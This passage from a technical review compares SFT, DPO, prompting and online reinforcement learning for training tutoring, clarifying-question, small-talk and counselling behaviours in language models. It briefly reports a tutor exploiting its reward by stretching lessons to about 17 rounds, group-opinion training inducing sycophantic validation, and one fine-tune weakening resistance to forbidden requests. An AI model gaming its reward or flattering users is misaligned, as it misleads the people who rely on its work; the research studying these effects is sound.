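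Qwen3-8B had the same problem when it was given only the conversation. Its share of replies without errors fell from 69.1% to 54.1% when the student was right, but rose from 21.5% to 42.2% when the student was wrong. The likely cause of the drop is that the replies in every preference pair were to a wrong solution, so the models learned what a good correction looks like but had no examples where no correction was needed.

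### Practising with simulated students

All these experiments used DPO offline, on replies collected before training began. Several newer tutoring projects instead use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new replies during training and receives a score for each. They often use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several replies to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

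In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to teach science to children. They started with SFT on 797 conversations based on questions from Chinese primary-school pupils, then used GRPO. The reward was higher for replies that called for deeper thinking and kept the child curious. One version also lost points for using scientific terms that the child was supposed to discover.

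In the test, each tutor had up to four turns with a simulated child on each of 30 questions. A lesson succeeded if the child stated the main idea and the tutor had used none of that idea's key terms.

| | Successful lessons | Lessons where the tutor leaked a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, no special prompt or training | 0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a Socratic prompt | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| SFT | 50.0% | 26.7% |
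| SFT, then GRPO with a penalty for leaks | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO without the penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-plus, prompted to avoid certain terms | 40.0% | 6.7% |

The first row shows that a large model answers directly by default, not that prompting fails, since a model a tenth of the size leaked far less with a Socratic prompt. Qwen-plus, which Wang and colleagues could only prompt, leaked least but had fewer successful lessons than the SFT model. A prompt can specify which words a tutor should avoid, but finding the question that leads a particular child to the idea takes more judgement.

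Each question is worth 3.3 points, so GRPO's lead over SFT is four lessons. Oddly, leaks were more common with the penalty for them, but that difference is only three lessons and could be chance. Counting key terms is also a rough measure, since a tutor could fully explain photosynthesis without using the word.

*Beyond Direct Answering* rewards individual replies, whereas *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores whole lessons. Its simulated student has a profile covering traits such as attention and perseverance, and a record, updated during the lesson, of which parts of the problem it has mastered. When the lesson ends, a judge model scores the tutor on eight qualities, such as accuracy, keeping the answer back, and getting the student to reflect on their own thinking. The tutor receives no reward for an unfinished lesson.

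The starting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training raised its average score from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, and its score for withholding the answer from 41.1 to 76.5, according to an outside judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores from the judge that supplied the training reward are reported separately for each stage.

| | Keeping the answer back | Prompting reflection | Average of all eight | Rounds per lesson |
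|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.8 | 50.0 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 57.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| SFT, then basic reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Full method | 89.3 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

SFT accounts for nearly half of the improvement in withholding the answer, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement in reflection. The basic version stretched lessons to almost 17 rounds, probably because asking more questions gave the tutor more chances to score. The full method balances the eight scores and penalises long lessons. The figures in this table may exaggerate the gains because they come from the same judge the tutor was trained against.

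In blind comparisons of complete lessons, teachers preferred the trained tutor to the starting model by 64.1% to 31.2%. But they preferred both GPT-5.1 (52.5% to 38.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash (55.8% to 38.1%) to the trained tutor, although these closed models were only prompted to teach Socratically. The outside judge gave Gemini 3 Flash 80.4 for withholding the answer, slightly more than the trained tutor, but gave GPT-5.1 only 51.6.

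Neither *Beyond Direct Answering* nor *PEARL* includes a DPO version, so they don't show that online training beats DPO. Petukhova and colleagues did test TutorRL, an earlier 7-billion-parameter tutor trained online with simulated students. When both models were given only the conversation, 39.8% of TutorRL's replies had no factual errors, compared with 48.4% for their own 8-billion-parameter DPO model. But the two tutors started from different models and trained on different data, and the test evaluated single replies, while TutorRL was trained to improve results over a whole conversation.

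### Asking about vague requests

A tutor is usually meant to hint, but a general assistant has to work out whether a question is needed. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 250 clear requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One obscures what the user wants done, and the other also removes details. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points" can become "Help me work on this article".

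Closed models rarely asked questions when requests were vague. When the purpose was vague but the details remained, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 1.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%. When the details were missing too, the rates ranged from 3.6% to 10.8%. Two people who looked at 100 of the vague requests thought nearly all of them called for a question, but they could also see the complete version of each request, which made it obvious what was missing.

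Guessing what the user wants sometimes works. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each final answer covered what the user had wanted, from 0 to 1. When only the purpose was vague, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60, the same as a fine-tuned Qwen model that asked questions 82% of the time. When details were missing as well, the fine-tuned model scored 0.63 and Claude scored 0.52. These are different models, but it makes sense that asking helps more when more information is missing.

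The table shows how often versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question first.

| | Purpose vague | Purpose and details vague | Clear request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions far more often, but slightly more often on clear requests than on those with a vague purpose. The model barely distinguished requests that needed a question from those that didn't. SFT did much better on both counts. The closed models didn't get this prompt, so it is unclear whether they would have asked more selectively.

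DialogGRPO is Zhang and colleagues' own method. Despite its name, it is offline. Before training, a larger model proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, a simulated user answers them, and the results form a map of possible conversations. Each question earns a reward for what it reveals immediately, plus the average result of the conversations that follow it. Training then maximises the average of

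exp(A / β) · log p(question | conversation so far)

where A is the number of standard deviations by which a question's reward exceeds the average for that point. If β is 1, a question one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 2.72, and a question one below gets 0.37. The method is therefore a kind of SFT in which better questions count for more. Unlike DPO, it never directly lowers the probability of a bad question. The exponential has the same source as the one in the DPO derivation.

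DialogGRPO beat SFT by only about six points on vague requests, but it also learned more from each question. When only the purpose was vague, it recovered 0.76 missing pieces of information per question, compared with 0.64 for SFT and 0.22 for the prompted model. Removing the reward for what follows a question lowered the quality of the final answers from 0.64 to 0.58, and from 0.67 to 0.60 when details were also missing. The comparison did not include a DPO version.

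### When the user doesn't know either

A question only helps if the user can answer it. Someone who wants a story with "a unique tone" may not know which tone until they see a few. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained assistants with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree. The user might first want a poem with an animal in it, then discover that the animal should be a pet, and later that it should be a cat. Before that last discovery, the user can't answer "What kind of pet?", but seeing a poem about a cat or a list of options can reveal the wish.

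To make training data, GPT-4o-mini and a prompted GPT-4.1 each replied at every turn. The reply that scored higher for uncovering the user's wishes, after a deduction for excessive length, was chosen, and the conversation continued from it. SFT used the chosen conversations, and DPO used the pairs of replies from the same conversations. One model, Qwen3-8B, also had a final stage of online GRPO with the simulated user. The trained models had the same system prompt as the prompted ones. The table shows the discovery score, which measures how many wishes the user had discovered after five turns, for creative writing, technical writing and drawing with code.

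| | Llama 3.1 8B: creative | Llama: technical | Llama: drawing | Qwen3-8B: creative | Qwen: technical | Qwen: drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Prompt | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 47.1 | 45.4 | 34.9 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| DPO | 40.5 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
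| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | – | – | – | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Prompting made Llama worse on all three tasks, by more than five points on technical writing and drawing. Given the same instruction to explore, Llama mostly asked questions that the user couldn't answer, while Qwen offered useful, concrete options.

SFT and DPO did almost equally well on Llama, and combining them usually worked best. Kim and colleagues examined the types of reply behind these scores in Qwen's creative writing. In 91% of three-turn stretches, the original model offered a single draft every turn. After SFT, it offered options or questions in all three turns 43% of the time, so it kept exploring when it should have been developing an idea. DPO after SFT gave a better balance. SFT may have led the model to overuse options partly because it trained only on conversations where options had worked, without any pairs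 in which a plain draft was the better reply.

DPO also carried over to new tasks better than SFT. Kim and colleagues took Llama models trained only on creative writing and tested them on other tasks, such as travel plans and website components. The model without this training scored 47.8, SFT 35.0, SFT followed by DPO 51.8, and DPO alone 54.6.

This is the only study in the group that applies both DPO and online reinforcement learning to the same model. GRPO added 1.2 points in creative writing, 0.7 in technical writing and 6.1 in drawing, although the drawing gain only brought the score back to the level of SFT alone. It also cut the text written per creative-writing conversation from about 2,900 tokens to 2,100. But GRPO followed DPO rather than replacing it, and no version had an equivalent amount of extra DPO, so part of the gain could come from longer training.

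Seventy-five people also used one of three Qwen versions for a writing task. Of those who used the version trained with SFT and then DPO, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the trained version's lead over the original is a difference of one person. The comments are more informative. Users of the prompted version complained that it wasted time before starting. Several users of the trained version felt that it had anticipated what they wanted, but others found its options overwhelming.

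### Moving between a task and small talk

When someone booking a hotel starts talking about a past holiday, a good assistant chats for a moment and then steers back to the booking. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, Yoon, Son and colleagues (2025) built TACT, a dataset of conversations that switch between tasks and small talk, often more than once, and used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B.

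Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the 3,009 preference pairs for DPO by choosing between replies from the SFT model and GPT-4o-mini. The comparison model was GPT-4o with four example conversations in its prompt. A switch is a change from one mode to the other, and a return is a change back to a mode the conversation had left earlier.

| | GPT-4o, few-shot | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches attempted per conversation | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
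| Switches the user went along with | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Returns attempted per conversation | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Returns the user went along with | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Small talk preferred to GPT-4o's, LLM judge | – | 23.2% | 40.9% |
| Small talk preferred to GPT-4o's, people | – | – | 70.1% |

GPT-4o changed the subject more often than the two trained models, but users went along with only 55% of its switches, compared with 98% of theirs. SFT had already taught the model when to change the subject. DPO barely affected that timing but improved the small talk itself.

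The two win rates for DPO look contradictory because the LLM judge could declare ties and often did, whereas the human raters had to pick a winner on each of four criteria, such as how interesting a reply was. The raters saw only 77 conversations and didn't rate the SFT model, so the evidence that DPO improved on SFT comes entirely from the LLM judge. That judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also chosen the training pairs, which may have inflated DPO's gain. Yoon and colleagues still have good evidence that people preferred the DPO model's small talk to few-shot GPT-4o's.

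### Why timing is hard to prompt for, and hard to learn from pairs

A warm tone suits almost every reply, so a model can follow "be warm" without considering what the user knows. "Ask when the request is unclear" requires the model to judge which requests are unclear, and ordinary training has given it little practice in that. The prompted Qwen that questioned clear requests and the GPT-4o that changed the subject too often both made the right kind of move at the wrong time. An instruction to withhold the answer for a whole lesson is more like an instruction about tone, since it applies at every turn until the student finds the answer. This may be why a prompt worked so well for Gemini 3 Flash as a tutor.

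Preference pairs can teach a model when to ask and when to answer, but only if they include both vague requests, where a question is preferred, and clear ones, where the direct answer is preferred. Without the clear requests, a model can learn to intervene when it isn't needed, like the tutors that found fault with correct solutions.

Preference pairs have a second weakness that is harder to fix. Judges usually rank the two replies immediately, but a question's value depends on what follows it. A judge who sees only "What's your budget?" can't tell whether the answer will change the recommendation. Fixed pairs also come from conversations led by another model. Once the trained model asks its own questions, students and users respond in ways the pairs don't cover, and an early mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations for the rest of the conversation. Online reinforcement learning lets the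 model practise recovering from its own mistakes.

It needs a simulated student or user at each training step, and real ones may be less cooperative. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user, for instance, always answers relevant questions, so an assistant trained with it could learn to ask more questions than real people will tolerate. The model can also exploit the reward, as the 17-round lessons suggest.

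DialogGRPO shows that a method can stay offline and still take later turns into account. The same should be possible with DPO. A developer could have the current model generate two different questions at the same point, continue both conversations to the end with a simulated user, and prefer the question that led to the better result. Repeating this with fresh conversations after each round of training, as DITTO does with single texts, would keep the pairs close to the model's current outputs, but none of these studies tried this approach.

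## Counselling a client who resists change

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people with mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less or giving up smoking. The counsellor holds back advice and tries to bring out the client's own reasons for changing. This is hardest when the client argues for staying the same, which counsellors call sustain talk. A good counsellor then "rolls with resistance" by reflecting what the client has said, respecting that the decision is theirs, and keeping the subject open for discussion.

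A counsellor can respond badly to resistance in two opposite ways. If a client says he has only five or six beers over a whole evening, the counsellor might capitulate by agreeing that this is fine and dropping the subject, or confront him by saying that it is too much and he should cut down. Having two opposite failures makes rolling with resistance an awkward target for preference training, because a rejected reply shows only one of them, and a model that learns to avoid it could drift towards the other.

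### Rejecting one failure at a time

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested whether this happens. They used AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 counselling demonstrations in which experts have labelled each utterance. They cut the transcripts at points just after sustain talk by the client, which gave 452 conversations for a model to continue. They split these by topic into 298 for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing, so the test topics were new to the trained models.

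A judge model scored possible replies on two scales from 0 to 3. Goal persistence measures whether a reply keeps the session directed at the change the client came to discuss. Attunement measures whether it reflects the client's position and respects their freedom to choose. A reply that rolls with resistance scores at least 2 on both. A reply that capitulates scores below 2 only on goal persistence, and a confrontational reply scores below 2 only on attunement.

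The preference sets shared a pool of good replies, some from real therapists and some from a prompted model, and differed only in the type of failure in the rejected replies. In one pair from the confrontation set, a client doesn't know where to begin. The chosen reply says that this makes sense and asks what feels most important right now. The rejected reply tells the client to set a quit date. Both score 3 for goal persistence, so the pair differs only in attunement.

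Chen and colleagues trained three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using LoRA and a β of 0.5. They used different model families to generate candidate replies, label the training data and judge the results, so that no model graded its own output. For each test conversation, they gave the final judge the trained and original models' replies in random order and asked two separate questions: which reply better maintained the goal, and which better respected the client's autonomy.

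### One sentence of instructions against training

On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues also tested SFT on the chosen replies and, separately, prompting without training. For the prompting test, they added one sentence instructing the model to reflect the client's position without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. The table gives win rates against the original model, counting ties as half a win, with 95% intervals in brackets.

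| Qwen3-8B | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |
| SFT on the chosen replies | 0.35 (0.28–0.43) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) |
| DPO against capitulation | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) |
| DPO against both failures | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |

The prompt improved attunement by far the most, with no clear loss of goal persistence. DPO against confrontation improved attunement about a third as much and reduced goal persistence. SFT also reduced goal persistence, with almost no improvement in attunement.

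One test example involves a man who drinks five or six beers. The original Qwen3 answered that this "can still be binge drinking" and asked how he felt about that. After DPO against confrontation, the model told him he had made a good point and that how the drinking happened mattered, not the total. It no longer argued with him, but it also dropped a reasonable concern. The share of replies containing a directive phrase such as "you should" or "have you considered" also fell, from 31.0% to 22.1%, while replies stayed about the same length.

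The loss of goal persistence is real but small. When the judge scored replies one at a time, average persistence fell from 2.923 before DPO to 2.915 after it, while attunement rose from 2.254 to 2.394. Nearly every reply was already close to the top of the persistence scale, so only a side-by-side comparison could detect the difference. The trained model usually still worked toward the goal, but less than the original did.

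### Two more models

Before training, Chen and colleagues sampled replies from each model to see how it tended to fail. The last two columns give the win rates after DPO against confrontation, averaged over three training runs.

| | Rolled with resistance | Capitulated | Confronted | Goal persistence after DPO | Attunement after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 8.5% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
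| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 3% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 7% | 24% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Goal persistence fell below parity in all nine runs, but attunement rose on only two of the three models. Qwen2.5 confronted clients the most and so had the most room to improve, yet its attunement did not rise, and its goal persistence fell as much as the others'. Llama used reflective phrases such as "it sounds like" in 66.2% of replies, up from 54.2%, and its replies became 13% shorter, while Qwen2.5's wording barely changed.

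Chen and colleagues didn't try the one-sentence prompt on Qwen2.5 or Llama, so its clear win rests on a single model.

### What β does to the trade-off

Chen and colleagues report that the trade-off grows steadily as β falls and the model is freer to leave its starting point, but in their results only the run at β = 0.05 differed. With the same random seed, β values of 0.5 and 0.3 gave identical win rates of 0.38 for goal persistence and 0.61 for attunement. At 0.05, the rates were 0.26 and 0.73. Even then, the model was less attuned than the prompted one and much less persistent, so no β they tried matched the prompt.

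A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, suggests why a very small β can be costly. Write c(y | x) for the probability of a reply y among the chosen replies to a prompt x, d(y | x) for its probability among the rejected ones, and q for the reference model. If each pair combines independent draws from c and d, the model p that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

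p(y | x) ∝ [c(y | x) / d(y | x)]^(1/β) · q(y | x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a reply is 1.1 times as common among the chosen replies as among the rejected ones. At a β of 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the reply's weight grows by a factor of 1.21. At 0.05 the exponent is 20 and the factor is 6.7. A small β therefore magnifies every slight difference between the two sides, including differences the developer never intended. If the confronting replies happen to pursue the goal a little harder than the chosen ones, the model learns to pursue it less.

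Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the formula is useful for predicting the direction of the effect but not much use for predicting its size.

### Rejecting replies the model would not write

DPO against capitulation barely changed Qwen3, although its training set was about as large as the confrontation set (499 pairs versus 527). The model already capitulated in only 8.5% of sampled replies, and even less often in the test, where it always chose the most likely next token. Reducing capitulation further could therefore shift very little probability to other replies.

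The same result means much less on the other two models, because Chen and colleagues found so few capitulating replies that they had just 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama. With batches of 16 and three passes through the data, those pairs allow roughly 4 and 9 updates, compared with about 100 for the confrontation set on Qwen3. Llama did slightly worse on goal persistence, losing 36 comparisons, winning 17 and tying 89.

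Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a pilot on Qwen3, in which a strong model playing a bad counsellor scripted all the rejected replies. The trained model ranked nearly 80% of the training pairs correctly, but its replies did not measurably change. After training against scripted confrontation, its win rates were 0.48 for goal persistence and 0.54 for attunement.

The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how much training changes the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a scripted reply from −60 to −80 and leaves that of the chosen reply unchanged. With a β of 0.1, the margin becomes 2 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. The model has learned the preference, but users see no difference because it would practically never have written the scripted reply anyway. An on-policy rejected reply is one the model does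 write, so making it less likely has to shift probability to other replies.

This explanation is plausible, but the pilot doesn't prove it, because the pilot also ran for one pass through the data instead of three, at half the learning rate used later. The paper's appendix attributes the pilot figures to the small update in one place and to the scripted replies in another. A run that used scripted replies with the longer training would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports none.

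Evidence from general chat is mixed as well. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, trained models either on pairs of their own replies or on pairs that other models had written. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose 9.5 points with its own replies and 3.1 with other models' replies. Zephyr-7B, which had only been through SFT, gained 5.6 points with its own replies and 12.7 with other models'. After that first round on other models' replies, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points with its own replies and 3.0 with more from other models. A model may first need training on good replies that it can't yet produce, and later benefit from training on its own mistakes. The three models in the counselling study were finished assistants, so they probably resemble Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than Zephyr.

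### Does DPO itself cause the loss of persistence?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimisation causes the loss of persistence and that attunement doesn't require that loss. The claim about attunement is well supported on Qwen3, where the prompt raised attunement a great deal without a clear loss of persistence. The claim about optimisation is much less certain.

By a rough calculation, the difference in win rate on goal persistence between the prompt (0.45) and DPO (0.40) is about as large as its standard error, and the intervals overlap. The prompted model lost a slightly larger share of its comparisons with the original (54%) than the DPO model did (52%), but DPO has the lower win rate because it won less often and tied more. DPO's interval is also too narrow, because the calculation counts three training runs on the same 142 conversations as 426 separate conversations.

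SFT is a bigger problem for the argument because it reduced persistence more than DPO did, without using any rejected replies. A penalty on confrontation therefore can't be the only cause. One possibility is that the chosen replies were less persistent than what Qwen3 already wrote. They needed a persistence score of only 2, while the original model averaged 2.92 on the test, so imitating them could easily lower persistence. DPO against capitulation used the same pool of chosen replies without this loss, but its rejected replies scored 0 or 1 for persistence, which would have pushed the model towards persistence.

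Theory also gives a reason to expect SFT and DPO to behave alike here. Pan and colleagues show that when the chosen replies are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model in training, DPO with a small β is close to SFT on the chosen replies plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Chen and colleagues rejected only the confronting samples and used a fairly large β, so this result doesn't apply exactly to their setup.

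The comparison also favoured the prompt, which told the model both to avoid arguing and to keep the session on course, whereas the confrontation pairs penalised only arguing. A prompt that said only "don't argue with the client" would have been a closer match, and it might have made the model less persistent. Chen and colleagues suggest training against both failures to avoid the trade-off, but their even mixture gave 0.42 and 0.58, closer to the version trained against confrontation alone than to the one trained against capitulation alone. They did not combine the prompt with DPO, although that combination worked best in the studies of spoken replies.

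The meaning of the persistence score is also open to question. Three people with two years of counselling training scored 96 replies without knowing where they came from. Their agreement averaged 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for goal persistence on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two of the coders agreed fairly well on persistence, at 0.65, but the third agreed with neither. Chen and colleagues say that this coder mistook pushiness for persistence. That is a little unfair, since the judge's instructions allow a lecture to score 3.

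The side-by-side comparisons are more reliable. When most of the coders preferred one reply on goal persistence, the judge agreed with them 76% of the time. But more persistence isn't always better counselling. In the AnnoMI transcripts, therapists in sessions that experts had rated as poor averaged 1.95 for persistence and 0.49 for attunement, while those in good sessions averaged 1.66 and 1.56. A model that starts at 2.92 for persistence could perhaps push a little less, but it shouldn't do so by agreeing with a heavy drinker's arguments against change.

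### Choosing between ways of giving support

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion about preference training in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*. They studied conversations with people in distress, for example after a break-up. The model has to choose one of eight strategies, such as validating an emotion, offering another perspective or planning a next step, and then write a reply that uses it.

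Zhao and colleagues used a tree search to expand 100 existing conversations into 423. At each turn, GPT-4o-mini rated the available strategies, wrote replies for the promising ones and simulated the distressed person for a few more turns. It also scored the supporter's replies for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy, with strategy weighted seven times as heavily as each of the others. The preference data used high-scoring replies as the chosen responses and low-scoring alternatives from the same turn as the rejected ones. SFT used a subset of the same data.

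The table shows the results with LoRA. The first number in each cell is macro F1, which measures how well the model's strategies match the reference answers and gives rare strategies the same weight as common ones. The second measures bias towards particular strategies, where lower is better.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8 / 1.18 | 19.8 / 2.47 | 31.3 / 1.33 |
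| One example in the prompt | 8.9 / 1.27 | 17.3 / 1.37 | 20.1 / 2.65 |
| SFT | 31.3 / 2.65 | 21.5 / 2.45 | 31.4 / 1.55 |
| DPO, random rejected strategies | 31.8 / 2.65 | 22.9 / 2.19 | 29.9 / 1.22 |
| DPO, low-scoring rejected strategies | 34.5 / 1.11 | 23.2 / 2.09 | 35.8 / 1.23 |

DPO chose better strategies than SFT on all three models, by 1.6 to 4.4 points. Human raters found its replies more acceptable than SFT's in 68.0% of comparisons and less acceptable in 20.3%, and more effective in 58.3% and less effective in 16.0%. The choice of rejected replies mattered, since picking the rejected strategies at random removed most of the gain on Llama and all of it on Gemma.

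The SFT baseline was weak, however, improving Llama's score by only 1.5 points at a learning rate of one millionth. Zhou, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on more data from the same source of conversations, with a learning rate ten times as high (*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, 2025). SFT raised the model's macro F1 from 6.8 to 41.3 and cut its bias from 3.85 to 0.83. The two studies used different test sets, so their scores aren't comparable, but SFT can evidently improve strategy choice far more than Zhao and colleagues' baseline suggests. When Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama and Qwen instead of using LoRA, they also gave SFT only one pass through the data, compared with three for DPO.

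On Qwen3, DPO against confrontation also did better than SFT on both scales, although the intervals overlap. The studies' results differ more on prompting. Zhao and colleagues either added a single random example to the prompt or asked the model to revise its own answer, and neither method included guidance on choosing a strategy. Chen and colleagues used a sentence that described exactly the behaviour they wanted, which probably explains why it worked better.

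The rejected replies also differed. In Zhao and colleagues' data, each conversation could have several unsuitable strategies, and a strategy that was wrong at one turn could be right at another. A model can't fit such pairs by shifting in one direction, as it can when every rejected reply is too confrontational. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the replies that the search added, so off-policy rejected replies did change behaviour here. A likely reason is that each reply is tied to one of eight strategies and a model gives most of them a reasonable probability, so penalising one affects what it does next. One example in the paper includes the same rejected sentence twice, under two strategy labels.

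Zhao and colleagues might have missed a trade-off like the one in motivational interviewing, because they did not separately measure whether the supporter kept to a goal. Their chosen replies were also longer than the rejected ones, at about 29 words against 23, so length could explain some of the raters' preference.

### Whole sessions, and closed models as counsellors

Read on its own, a reply can look like giving in when the counsellor is only waiting for a better moment. In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) therefore ranked replies by the conversation that followed. Their model, Llama-2-7B, wrote several replies at each turn of a motivational interview. GPT-3.5 played the patient for up to five further steps and then scored each version of the conversation. The best and worst replies formed a DPO pair, and the process ran for seven rounds.

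The average score rose from 3.45 to 3.98. Without the look-ahead, it peaked at 3.78 in the fourth round and then fell to 3.57. The difference between the two peaks wasn't statistically significant overall, but it was on the questionnaire about the patient's relationship with the therapist. Baruch and colleagues didn't compare DPO with prompting or SFT. They also started from a model that had never been trained to follow instructions, so it had plenty of room to improve. Only one of the 22 questions was about motivation, so a warm counsellor who dropped the subject could have scored well on most of the others.

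Simulated clients can also make a counsellor look better than it is, because many of them give in after a few turns. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 19 counsellors on a more stubborn simulated client. Its resistance depends on its beliefs and on what the counsellor says. An LLM judge gave prompted GPT-5.4 the highest score for cognitive therapy skills, 9.33. Qin and colleagues argue that it got this score by avoiding conflict, since the prompted general-purpose models mostly explained psychology or asked for information when the client resisted.

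Qin and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Clients resisted GPT-5.4 in 26% of turns and their own trained counsellor in 23%, so GPT-5.4's conversations weren't easier. The therapists who rated the conversations saw six specialised systems but never GPT-5.4 on its own, so their ratings can't show that the judge overrated it.

Those therapists most liked a hybrid system in which a small model, trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, picked the strategy for each turn and GPT-5.4 wrote the reply. It scored 4.05 out of 5 for making progress after resistance, compared with 3.51 when a small trained model wrote the replies as well. People who can't train a closed model could do the same by training a small open-weight model to choose the strategy and putting its choice in the closed model's prompt.

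A small model can sometimes beat a closed one on single replies. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with repeated rounds of DPO on its own replies won 77% of comparisons with GPT-4o, even with a limit on length. GPT-4o was the judge, so any bias towards its own writing would have counted against Llama. But GPT-4o applied principles of good counselling that the study itself had proposed, and a reluctant client might not accept a reply that follows them.

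## Matched comparisons of SFT and DPO, and their side effects

Many comparisons of SFT and DPO change something besides the training method. The preference-trained biology tutors, for example, were trained on twice as many conversations as the SFT versions. A matched comparison uses the same starting model, prompts and chosen replies for both methods, so they differ only in the loss and in DPO's use of rejected replies.

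Matched comparisons can also reveal side effects of training. Counselling models that became more attuned to reluctant clients pursued the client's goal less, and SFT for neuroticism made another model less resistant to forbidden requests. Researchers can easily miss such effects because they often measure only the change they intended.

### Opinions that came with a tone

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained models to express the opinions of 13 social groups in the United States, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. They paired each group with each of four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for each of the 52 pairings they trained one copy of the model with SFT and another with DPO. Although the training targeted opinions, several of the side effects they measured were matters of style.

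The data came from Pew Research Center surveys. A language model turned each survey question into a casual message and wrote short replies arguing for the different answers. In each pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argued for another. SFT used only the chosen replies.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often a model gave its highest probability to a group's most common answer on about 265 new questions. They reported an average of 39.8% before training, 44.7% after SFT and 47.1% after DPO. DPO gained more than SFT in 83% of the 52 pairings, counting each of two ties as half a win. Its lead was less consistent on OLMo-3-7B, at 8 of the 13 groups.

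This test suits DPO because it compares the probabilities of ready-made replies, which is close to what the DPO loss trains. It doesn't measure how often the models would express those opinions in their own words. A one-line prompt reached 40.9% but only told the model that the user belonged to the group, so it was a poor test of prompting.

To look for side effects, Zhao and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 for validation (how strongly they affirm the poster), indirectness (how much they hedge) and framing (how fully they accept the poster's account). The table gives the average score and the share of the 52 trained models that scored lower than the original model.

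| | Average, SFT | Average, DPO | Lower than original, SFT | Lower than original, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 2.52 | 2.80 | 81% | 46% |
| Indirectness | 1.93 | 3.33 | 100% | 48% |
| Framing | 4.64 | 4.41 | 6% | 65% |

SFT made all 52 models blunter, by more than a point on the five-point scale. It usually also made them less validating but more willing to accept the author's version of events. Models trained with DPO stayed close to the original model on all three measures.

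Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reference model limited DPO's side effects, though they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is the training data. The instructions for writing both the chosen and rejected replies asked for two to five sentences that took a side without hedging. SFT therefore taught the bluntness along with the opinions, whereas DPO trains on the margin between the two replies, where a shared habit largely cancels out. DPO also ran at half of SFT's learning rate, which may have limited its side effects, although it still shifted the opinions further than SFT did.

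If this explanation is right, SFT's side effect was a feature of the training replies that the model did not learn through DPO. A developer who wanted a plain-spoken chatbot could train one with SFT on these replies, but DPO on these pairs would barely help.

### Why the choice of score reverses the verdict

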